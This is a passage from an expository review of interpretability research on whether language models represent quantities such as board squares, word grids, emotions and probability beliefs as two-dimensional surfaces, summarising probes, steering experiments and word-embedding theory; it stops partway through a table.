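With 64 numbers per square vector, the probe can give every square its own axis and reproduce any set of linear probes, so its accuracy would not be evidence of how the squares are related. Lee and colleagues therefore used 52 numbers, too few for every square to have its own axis. Two numbers were enough for a square's contents, because only the differences between the scores for the three possible contents matter. The probe still reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probes.

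Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary probes by keeping only their strongest directions. With as many parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed probes reached only 85% accuracy. The researchers took this as evidence that the representation has structure beyond being low-dimensional. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the tensor product probe's directions were trained for accuracy, while the compression kept the directions with the largest weights. The tensor product probe also saves few dimensions. It reads up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions of the activation, while the compressed probes needed 120 to reach 99% accuracy.

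The square vectors reflected the board's layout. For each square with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the n squares with the nearest vectors. About 60% of these were true neighbours, whereas random vectors would give about 11%. Most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

To check how much of this came from the method, they trained the same probe on two kinds of artificial data. One used boards from real games, but replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its contents. The other used boards whose squares had random, independent contents. For each probe, they calculated how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors depended on how many rows and columns apart the squares were.

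| Source of the square vectors | Variation explained by row and column gaps |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Random vectors, boards from games | 24% |
| Boards with random contents | 3% |

There are 63 combinations of row and column gap for 2,016 pairs of squares, so unrelated vectors would also score about 3%. The statistics of real boards can create a partial grid even when the code for each square is random, as the 24% score shows. The grid in Othello-GPT's activations is considerably stronger.

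Nearby squares were most similar when they shared a row, column or diagonal, so the layout doesn't depend only on distance. Players trap discs along these lines. The similarity may therefore reflect which squares affect each other in play, and track closeness on the board only as a consequence.

The model doesn't determine the square vectors uniquely, which is a problem for comparing them. The probe could stretch or shear all 64 vectors, reverse the change in its map from activations to *B*, and give exactly the same scores. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Othello-GPT in *From States to Dynamics*. The angle between its vectors for square contents changed from 131° to 105° between training runs, with no change in accuracy. The comparison with artificial data reduces the concern about the grid, but repeating it over several runs would make it more convincing.

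Another remedy is to compare the directions for each square in activation space, because those don't change when the probe rearranges its internal vectors. One could apply the additive test, by row and column, to the 64 directions for "mine". The interaction between row and column would account for none of the variation if the directions formed a flat grid, and for 49/63, or 78%, if they were all perpendicular and equally long. The result for Othello-GPT would probably be closer to 78%, given how many dimensions the board takes up.

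Lee and colleagues also tried a version with separate vectors for rows and columns. It worked when each vector had eight numbers, but that is again enough to reproduce any set of linear probes. The eight row vectors were nearly perpendicular, so they didn't place the rows in order. This leaves little evidence that Othello-GPT has one feature for a square's row and another for its column.

Editing the model's representation of the board worked almost perfectly with both the tensor product probe and ordinary probes, which use very similar directions. The edits therefore don't show that the model itself separates squares from their contents, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

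Cao and colleagues trained probes on this model to tell legal moves from three kinds of illegal move, and plotted the resulting directions for each square in two dimensions. The plot separated the kinds of move, but it preserved the order of the distances between directions less well than a plot of data with no structure did (0.504 compared with 0.574 on their measure). They advise against interpreting the plot's finer details.

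### A bag of heuristics

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, but they don't show how it computes the board from a list of moves. According to the "bag of heuristics" objection, it relies on many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and usually but not always correct, rather than one general rule for trapping discs.

For example, when a player moves at A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". If B4 or C4 is actually "mine", this shift is wrong and later layers have to correct it.

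*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for rules that describe individual neurons by fitting a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the contents of the squares. Neurons that detect whether a move would trap a disc were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

The objection matters for the grid because a general rule could use the layout. If "one square to the right" were the same vector everywhere, the model could apply one procedure anywhere on the board. Separate rules for separate places do not require such a vector. Neighbouring squares might have similar directions only because they take part in many of the same rules.

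Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts too. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal moves, so the model may be able to predict legal moves without computing the whole board. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

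One reply to the objection is that an eight-layer transformer has to make many checks in parallel, because a game can last 60 moves and the model can't replay them one after another in eight steps. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a long list of local checks to someone watching the processor. If a short description generates all the model's rules, they may still amount to an algorithm.

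The objection also concerns how the model calculates the board, and a model could calculate an accurate representation of the board from crude rules. Singh and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT has only one such representation. They removed the directions that their probes had found after layer 5 and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they took as proof that the representation is unique.

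But 33% accuracy is suspiciously low. In Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" would be right about half the time, and guessing from the contents of neighbouring squares should do better. Unless Singh and colleagues made the three answers equally common, the new probes may have trained badly.

More seriously, a model can behave inconsistently even when the board can be read from its activations. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Keyon Vafa and others tested a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, the model would accept a move after one opening and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't treat identical boards differently in this way, perhaps because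 random play gave it more varied routes to each position.

### Grids learned from a prompt

Othello-GPT has only 25 million parameters and was trained only on Othello moves, so it may be a poor guide to general language models. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the Othello experiments to larger and more recent language models. Beckmann and Queloz report that the models' board representations were strikingly similar despite their different designs. The models' vectors for move tokens also clustered by board location. But these models were also trained to predict Othello moves, so the results don't show what a model learns from ordinary text.

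The word grids that Wurgaft and colleagues steered on come from a general model without further training. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of task, in which the prompt lists the words met on a random walk across a grid of unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand".

As the list got longer, the model's predictions improved and the average activations for the words came to form a grid in the first two principal components. Since the placement was random, the layout can't come from the words' usual meanings. Park and colleagues measured the layout with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up how far apart the activations of neighbouring words are. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that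 this allows it to do the task.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in Llama 3.1 8B but disputed that conclusion. With a 4 × 4 grid, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours after roughly 1,000 words. Arditi argues that simple copying is enough to do this. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" when "apple" appears again, which is always a valid step.

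Transformers are known to copy in this way using two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between tokens. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's activation. An induction head uses this information to find words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Arditi switched off the strongest heads of each kind.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the first two components |
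|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Clear |
| 32 other heads, at random | About 85% | Not reported |
| 32 top induction heads | About 40% | Still visible |
| 32 top previous-token heads | About 30% | Disrupted |

In the third row, the grid survived while accuracy fell by more than half, which is strong evidence that the grid isn't enough for the task. The last row suggests that the previous-token heads create the grid. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Over many occurrences, a word's average activation blends its own with those of all its neighbours.

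Arditi tested this idea with 16 random vectors in place of the model's activations. The vectors showed no layout at first. After he added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors, PCA produced a clear 4 × 4 grid.

The mixing strengthens patterns that vary smoothly across the grid. When neighbours have similar values, adding their average nearly doubles the pattern, but in a checkerboard pattern neighbours have opposite values, so adding their average cancels it. The two smoothest patterns run from left to right and from top to bottom, so they become the first two principal components. For Arditi's formula, these two components should account for only a little over a third of the variation between the 16 averages, so a plot of them would show an orderly grid but leave out most of the differences between the words.

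If this explanation is right, the model represents two consecutive words at each step, and the grid may appear only when researchers average activations over many steps. Individual activations in Llama tended to lie between the average for the current word and the average for the previous word. At the word "math", for instance, the activation was in one place if the previous word was "plane" and in another if it was "egg".

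Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only late in it. Real attention heads also transform what they copy, whereas his formula adds the neighbours' vectors unchanged.

In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, steering along a grid of this kind moved the model's predictions smoothly from one square to the next. This is evidence that the model does use the grid, since later layers respond to positions on it, but the model may not normally use it to find a word's neighbours.

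Two other studies of the same task provide limited evidence for a map. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which studied grids and other structured prompts, found that the effective number of dimensions in the activations fell as the context grew. This is consistent with a map, but mixing neighbours could have the same effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested how well models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters trace grids of 9 and 16 words, but it scored only the probability on valid neighbours. Its plots mark when copying an earlier step becomes possible, and a good score after that needn't involve a map.

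A model with a usable map should be able to do more than continue the walk. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models often form the right layout, including for 5 × 5 grids, but can't use it flexibly. Another informative test would be to leave one connection out of the walk, so that two neighbouring words never follow each other. Copying earlier steps would not lead the model to predict a step between them, but a map built from the other steps would still place them side by side.

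## Are emotions and probability estimates represented on surfaces?

Language models arrange emotions mainly from unpleasant to pleasant and, less clearly, from calm to excited. Two separate directions explain this arrangement at least as well as a single surface. The evidence for a surface is stronger for probability estimates. When a model infers the mean and spread of a list of random numbers, its activations seem to form a curved sheet that isn't the sum of a mean part and a spread part. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences represent their estimates on a triangle, whose two coordinates depend on each other because probabilities must sum to one.

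### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions with two coordinates. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger has higher arousal. In 1980, James Russell proposed that emotions lie roughly on a circle in this plane, an arrangement he called the circumplex.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these coordinates in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average to get one vector per emotion. They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text.

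The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of the variation, and the second explained 15%. Across the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Since PCA doesn't use the ratings, this is good evidence that valence is a major part of how the model arranges emotions. But the two components leave 59% of the variation unexplained, and in some layers arousal was split between the second and third components. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the result surprising, and expected that even simple word vectors might show something similar.

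*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B with a new set of stories by Claude. The valence axis was stable. The arousal axis appeared only in late layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions, so Hollowell didn't count it as replicated. Before the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token, the correlation with human ratings was already 0.48 for valence, compared with 0.18 for arousal. Much of the valence axis may therefore reflect the words in the stories, while the model has to compute arousal from context.

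Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted the axes to ratings instead. They calculated vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts and asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal. They then used regression to find the combination of principal components that best predicted each rating, and made the two axes perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal.

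Combining several components raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.87. That is weak evidence by itself, because a regression with several components can easily fit 27 ratings. In a harder test, Sun and colleagues projected the activations for 44,728 single words onto the axes and compared the results with human ratings.

| Study | Model | Compared with human ratings of | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
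| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 45 emotions | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.23 means the arousal axis accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the human ratings. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This can't be the full explanation if the raters also judged single words.

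The arousal axis also depended more on whose ratings they used. Replacing the model's ratings with human ones turned the valence axis by less than 26° in every layer of all three models tested, but they could guarantee only that the arousal axis turned by less than about 50°.

### A circle, a disc or a V

Sun and colleagues describe the emotions as forming a circle. They measured this by fitting a circle to the points and dividing the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would have an infinite score, and an evenly filled disc would score 2.83. The three models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76. With only 27 points, these scores are not good evidence for a circle rather than a disc.

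Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions form a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart using the model's activations. They then laid the emotions out in a plane, using the classifier's accuracy as the distance between each pair. The layout matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, but in only 17 of Mistral 7B's 32.

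The V is psychologically plausible, because people tend to find strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, more arousing than mild ones. But it also resembles the arch that PCA produces from a single quantity, so a model that represented only valence could seem to represent arousal too. When Choi and Weber measured distances along the V instead of straight across it, a single dimension captured more of the layout.

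Arousal doesn't seem to be only an arch, though. An arch would put emotions with the same valence at the same height, but in Claude the arousal axis separated "enthusiastic" from "fulfilled", which are both pleasant.

Choi and Weber also found that the differences between emotions were spread over many dimensions. By their measure, Gemma's representations of 20 emotions had about 17 effective dimensions, out of a possible 19. Their distances may exaggerate this. The classifiers for Gemma were over 90% accurate on average, so most pairs of emotions came out almost equally far apart, and 20 equally spaced points would need all 19 dimensions. Even so, valence and arousal appear to be only two broad patterns in the larger space a model uses to represent emotions.

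### Steering emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues showed that Claude uses its emotion vectors. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. However, they added vectors for individual emotions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses valence and arousal as coordinates.

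Sun and colleagues did steer along the two axes. They gave Llama 130 emotionally neutral prompts and used another model to score the valence and arousal of Llama's answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how the scores changed at the greatest steering strength.

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Excited | Negligible | +0.50 |
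| Calm | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering arousal barely changed valence, as expected if the two are separate. But steering towards pleasantness raised arousal almost as much as steering towards excitement did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the human tendency to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant text as more arousing. The scoring model learned from human ratings, so the link could come from how it scores text rather than from Llama's activations.

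Steering at the greatest strength may also have damaged the model's writing. In their other tests of Llama, 29–71% of answers were abnormal when they steered arousal that strongly, and 84–94% were abnormal when they steered towards unpleasantness. But the effects grew steadily with steering strength, so they probably aren't just a result of broken text.

### One emotional feature or two

The V shape makes valence and arousal dependent, which is evidence that they form a single feature under Engels and colleagues' definition. But the dependence may come from the inputs, as with the locations of towns, because texts may rarely describe intense feelings that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

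The axes have different effects, which supports treating them as two features. Steering along them also changed how often the models refused requests and agreed with users, and arousal had the more consistent effect. Random directions had little effect, even those within the plane. This is puzzling because every direction in the plane is a mixture of the two axes and should have some of their effects.

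*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) offers less support for separate valence and arousal axes. It built three-dimensional emotion spaces from sparse-autoencoder features, and every dimension correlated with both valence and arousal. Separate axes are still possible, because the dimensions could be at an angle to them.

A more direct test would compare four emotions. In an additive code, the step from "sad" to "angry" would be the same as the step from "content" to "excited", because both raise arousal without changing valence much. If the two steps differed consistently across many such sets of four, that would show that the two coordinates interact. So far, the evidence supports a strong valence direction and a weaker arousal direction better than a single emotional surface.

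### The mean and spread of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied two coordinates they could set exactly, the mean μ (centre) and standard deviation σ (spread) of a normal distribution, or bell curve. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from this distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

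They first varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, then the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set of activations formed a smooth curve in the principal components at layer 14 of 16, and the two curves were roughly perpendicular. Separate probes could identify each mean with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only on nearby ones. This suggests that no single direction represents the mean over its whole range.

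The curvature affected steering. To move the prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, Sarfati and colleagues first moved the last-layer activation in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. The mean changed as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. When they instead followed the curve through the average activations for the intermediate means, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100.

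Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the full sheet is an additive code. Starting from the activation for μ = 500 and σ = 100, they added the shift for a new mean and the shift for a new spread, each taken from its own curve. The results didn't match the actual average activations for those combinations. This is the most direct evidence that two quantities interact in a general language model's representation of them, although the mismatch is shown only in a plot and its size isn't measured.

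Some interaction is to be expected from the formula for a normal distribution. The logarithm of the probability of a number *x* is

(μ/σ²) *x* − (1/(2σ²)) *x*² + a constant.

Apart from a rescaling step, a language model calculates the logarithms of its output probabilities as weighted sums of the values in its final activation. The quantities μ/σ² and 1/σ² would therefore be more convenient coordinates than the mean μ and the spread σ. Raising the mean by 100 adds 0.01 to μ/σ² if the spread is 100, but 0.04 if the spread is 50. The effect of changing the mean would then depend on the spread, even if the model used a simple additive code for μ/σ² and 1/σ².

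But a perfectly additive code of that kind would conflict with the steering results. The point halfway between the activations for means of 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 and a spread of exactly 100, so straight-line steering would have worked. The model's probabilities may depart from the formula for numbers far from the mean, which would bend the sheet.

It is also unclear whether the sheet represents beliefs about the distribution or only predictions of the next number. Sarfati and colleagues recorded the activation at the comma before each new number, where the model is about to predict it. When they switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover, even though the numbers were no more spread out than before. A wide prediction can therefore mean either that the numbers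 vary a lot or that the model is unsure of their mean, much as positions between two weekdays in late layers represent uncertainty about the answer.

### Beliefs on a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. The transformer saw only the letters, so it had to estimate the current state to predict the next letter well. The researchers could calculate the best possible belief about that state at every step.

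Their process has three states. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

A belief is a list of three probabilities, one for each state. Before any letters, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A, it becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, an ideal observer first allows for a possible change of state, then multiplies each probability by that state's chance of emitting B:

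| State | Belief after A | After a possible move | Chance of B | Product | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.0579 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.0967 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.0085 | 0.052 |

The products add up to about 0.163, which is the probability of seeing a B after an A. Dividing each product by this total gives the new belief.

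Since the three probabilities sum to one, any two determine the third, and every belief is a point on a flat triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. In the example, the belief starts at the centre, moves close to the corner for state 1, and then to a point near the edge between states 1 and 2. Over all possible sequences, the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

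Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations, and recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal remained clear when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, every prediction fell at the centre of the triangle. The regression's predictions would lie on a plane whatever the activations looked like, because its targets do, but it couldn't produce the detailed pattern by chance.

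The beliefs can be decoded from the transformer, but Shai and colleagues ran no interventions, so the result doesn't show that the transformer uses them. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the transformer updates its beliefs as an ideal observer would.

The triangle could represent predictions instead of beliefs. In this process, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for the other letters and their corresponding states. The predictions therefore form the same triangle at about two-thirds the size.

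To separate beliefs from predictions, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a second process, in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between its activations matched distances between beliefs much better (*R*² = 0.95) than distances between predictions (0.31). This is good evidence that transformers can represent beliefs as well as predictions. But the second process has five hidden states, so its beliefs have four free coordinates rather than the two of a surface. The pattern also appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

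### Probabilities that sum to one

Two probabilities on the triangle can't vary independently. If state 1 has a probability of 0.85, state 2 can have at most 0.15. An evenly filled triangle is irreducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, because independent coordinates would fill a rectangle. Its separability index is 1 − ln 2 nats, or about 0.44 bits. That is about twice the value for a disc, but below the 0.5 bits that they treated as small.

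The dependence between the three probabilities is a weak reason to call the triangle a single feature, because it follows from the rule that probabilities sum to one. A transformer could have three one-dimensional features, one for the probability of each state, and their strengths would still form a triangle. The triangle also has three natural directions, one toward each corner, whereas a disc has none.

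The dependence disappears if the coordinates are instead the probability of state 1 and the share of the remaining probability that belongs to state 2. Each can take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the other, and on an evenly filled triangle they are statistically independent. The definition doesn't count this as a separation because it allows only rotations and shifts. The second coordinate is also undefined at the corner for state 1, where no probability remains to divide, just as hue is undefined at grey.

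Updating a belief requires all three probabilities because the last step divides by their total, but that would be true however the transformer stored them. Shai and colleagues say that one belief may involve several features and that one feature may appear in several beliefs.

### Two beliefs at once

A process with two separate hidden parts provides a clearer test. Suppose each part has two states, and let *p* be the probability that one part is in its first state and *q* the probability that the other is. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares two ways of representing the two parts. A joint representation stores a probability for each of the four combinations of states, such as *pq* for both parts being in their first state. A factored representation gives each part its own subspace, perpendicular to the other's.

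If the parts are independent, both representations have two coordinates, *p* and *q*. The factored representation is a flat square and an additive code, meaning a sum of a function of *p* and a function of *q*. The joint representation is a curved sheet in three dimensions because it includes *pq*, which can't be written as such a sum. If *p* and *q* vary independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the interaction between them accounts for a seventh of the variance in the joint representation and none in the factored one.

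The factored representation also takes up less space. For parts with *n*₁, *n*₂, … states, the two need the following numbers of dimensions:

- joint: *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … − 1
- factored: (*n*₁ − 1) + (*n*₂ − 1) + …

A joint probability distribution over two parts with three states each takes eight dimensions to represent, but a separate distribution for each part fits in a triangle, so the pair takes only four. With ten such parts, the joint distribution takes 59,048 dimensions and the separate ones take 20 in total.

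*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that influence each other. It reports that transformers represent beliefs about each agent separately, and that these representations affect the output. It hypothesizes that a network trained on such data needs at most as many dimensions as a factored representation. The beliefs about each agent could still form an irreducible triangle, but the network would add the triangles together instead of building one larger shape.

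## Why would training on text produce two-dimensional surfaces?

Words for nearby things tend to appear near each other in text. January often appears with February, and Oregon with Washington. A model that compresses these patterns gives such words similar vectors, which is enough to produce rings, curves and maps. For two quantities such as day and hour, the same reasoning predicts two separate structures in the leading principal components, even if the quantities also interact. This reasoning doesn't predict that the model will use any of these shapes.

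### From word counts to waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory for word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older methods such as word2vec assign to words. These methods learn only from how often each pair of words appears close together, so those counts determine the geometry of the embeddings.

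Let *P*ᵢ be the probability of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability that words *i* and *j* appear within a few words of each other. The theory starts from this matrix:

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

An entry is positive if its two words appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. Its value is usually close to log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying the list by the matrix scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Word2vec approximately learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the words' positions along one axis.

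Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Number the months *t* = 0 to 11 and give each one the value cos(2π*kt*/12), a wave that rises and falls *k* times a year. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve, where the weights depend only on distance. Months equally far ahead and behind get equal weight, so the wave doesn't shift and only its height changes. Every such wave is therefore an eigenvector, with the eigenvalue

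λₖ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12),

where *C*(*d*) is the matrix entry for months *d* apart and the sum runs over *d* = 0 to 11.

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. Together, the two waves put the months on a circle:

√λₖ (cos(2π*kt*/12), sin(2π*kt*/12)), up to a constant.

If *C* falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, and the first two principal components place the months in order around a ring. The wave with *k* = 2 comes next and bends the ring into a saddle. This would explain why Mistral 7B's month ring bends into a third component.

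Years don't form a cycle, so their waves have slightly different frequencies. The first two components then trace an open arch, which can make one quantity look like two in a PCA plot.

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. For both months and years, the matrix entries fell roughly exponentially with distance. The predicted curves closely resembled those in the word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

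Some departures from the theory also make sense. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. "May" sits off the ring because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the components for the word embeddings. When a prompt to Gemma made clear that "May" was a month, the activation for the word moved towards the ring over successive layers.

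These comparisons were mostly visual. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured how well the predicted and actual positions matched for months, using a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels. This strongly supports the theory for word embeddings, where the link between counts and vectors is close to exact.

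### Maps as waves in two directions

The same argument works for places if the co-occurrence of two place names depends only on the distance between them. The eigenvectors are then waves across a map. On a square map whose edges wrap round, the four slowest waves are a sine and a cosine running north–south and a sine and a cosine running east–west. The next four run diagonally, so their value at a place depends on both its latitude and its longitude.

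Those diagonal waves count as an interaction under the additive test. If eigenvalues fall as waves get shorter, the first four components contain separate codes for latitude and longitude, and the interaction appears only in components five to eight. The theory therefore predicts a curved sheet that isn't fully additive, although its first four components are.

It also explains why linear probes recover coordinates so easily. A probe for latitude can add up several north–south waves to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave makes the approximation closer. Karkada and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for an idealised grid. Under their bound, ten components leave at most 14% of the variation in a single quantity unexplained. A map needs about 85 components for the same guarantee, because many of them are waves in other directions.

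Their proof also implies that diagonal waves contribute nothing to a probe for latitude or longitude on such a grid. In the map results, excellent probes for both coordinates would therefore not show whether the coordinates interact, even if much of the variation lay in those waves.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on the 48 contiguous US states, although it was meant to cover findings on cities. They assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres, calculated the eigenvectors numerically, and coloured a map by each one. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors.

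This is weaker evidence than the results for months. Karkada and colleagues chose the two constants in the exponential by eye and compared the maps by eye. They also dropped Gemma's first component, which tracked whether a state's name takes two tokens. Almost any representation that makes neighbouring states similar would produce slow patterns, whatever the reason for the similarity.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to spheres, where the slowest waves are the three coordinates of a point. They suggest this explains the sky sphere in large language models. In four stargazing guides totalling only 131,000 tokens, word counts alone gave a rough sphere, with an average cosine similarity to the true positions of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. But they had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their counts matched positions in the sky, so the result shows only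 that some text contains the pattern.

### Erasing the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues found that the ring of months survived even after they erased the information about how often months appear together. They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence matrix. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as though months appeared together exactly as often as chance would produce, and left the other entries alone.

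With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a ring in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the original values that had been erased.

The information survived in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word *i* has a favourite time of year *t*ᵢ, and its frequency at time *t* is

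*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where *g* is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. Translation symmetry then follows from the seasons, without any assumption about month names in particular.

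The edit changed 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing a few entries barely affects them. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the erased entries exactly, but one with 1,000 dimensions has to keep the broad patterns and drop most exceptions.

In a smaller version of the test, Karkada and colleagues used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero. The ring still appeared. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

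These experiments make the theory much more plausible for large models, whose training text contains many indirect clues to what words mean. They also make it harder to test, because no small set of sentences accounts for a shape.

### Day and hour together

The theory can be extended to two variables. The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Treat each of the 168 combinations of day and hour as a single word, such as "Tuesday-9am", and suppose that all are equally common. Suppose also that the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is a day part times an hour part:

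*R* = [1 + cos(2πΔ*d*/7)] × [1 + 0.8 cos(2πΔ*h*/24)],

where Δ*d* and Δ*h* are the differences in day and hour. The day part is 2 for the same day and about 0.1 for days three apart. The hour part is 1.8 for the same hour and 0.2 for hours twelve apart. Two mentions of the same day and hour would therefore appear together 3.6 times as often as chance would produce.

When a matrix is a product of this kind, each of its eigenvectors is a day pattern multiplied by an hour pattern, and its eigenvalue is the product of the two eigenvalues. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, used this fact for words with yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal. In the example, scaled so that the constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 1, the results are:

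| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | None, since PCA subtracts the mean |
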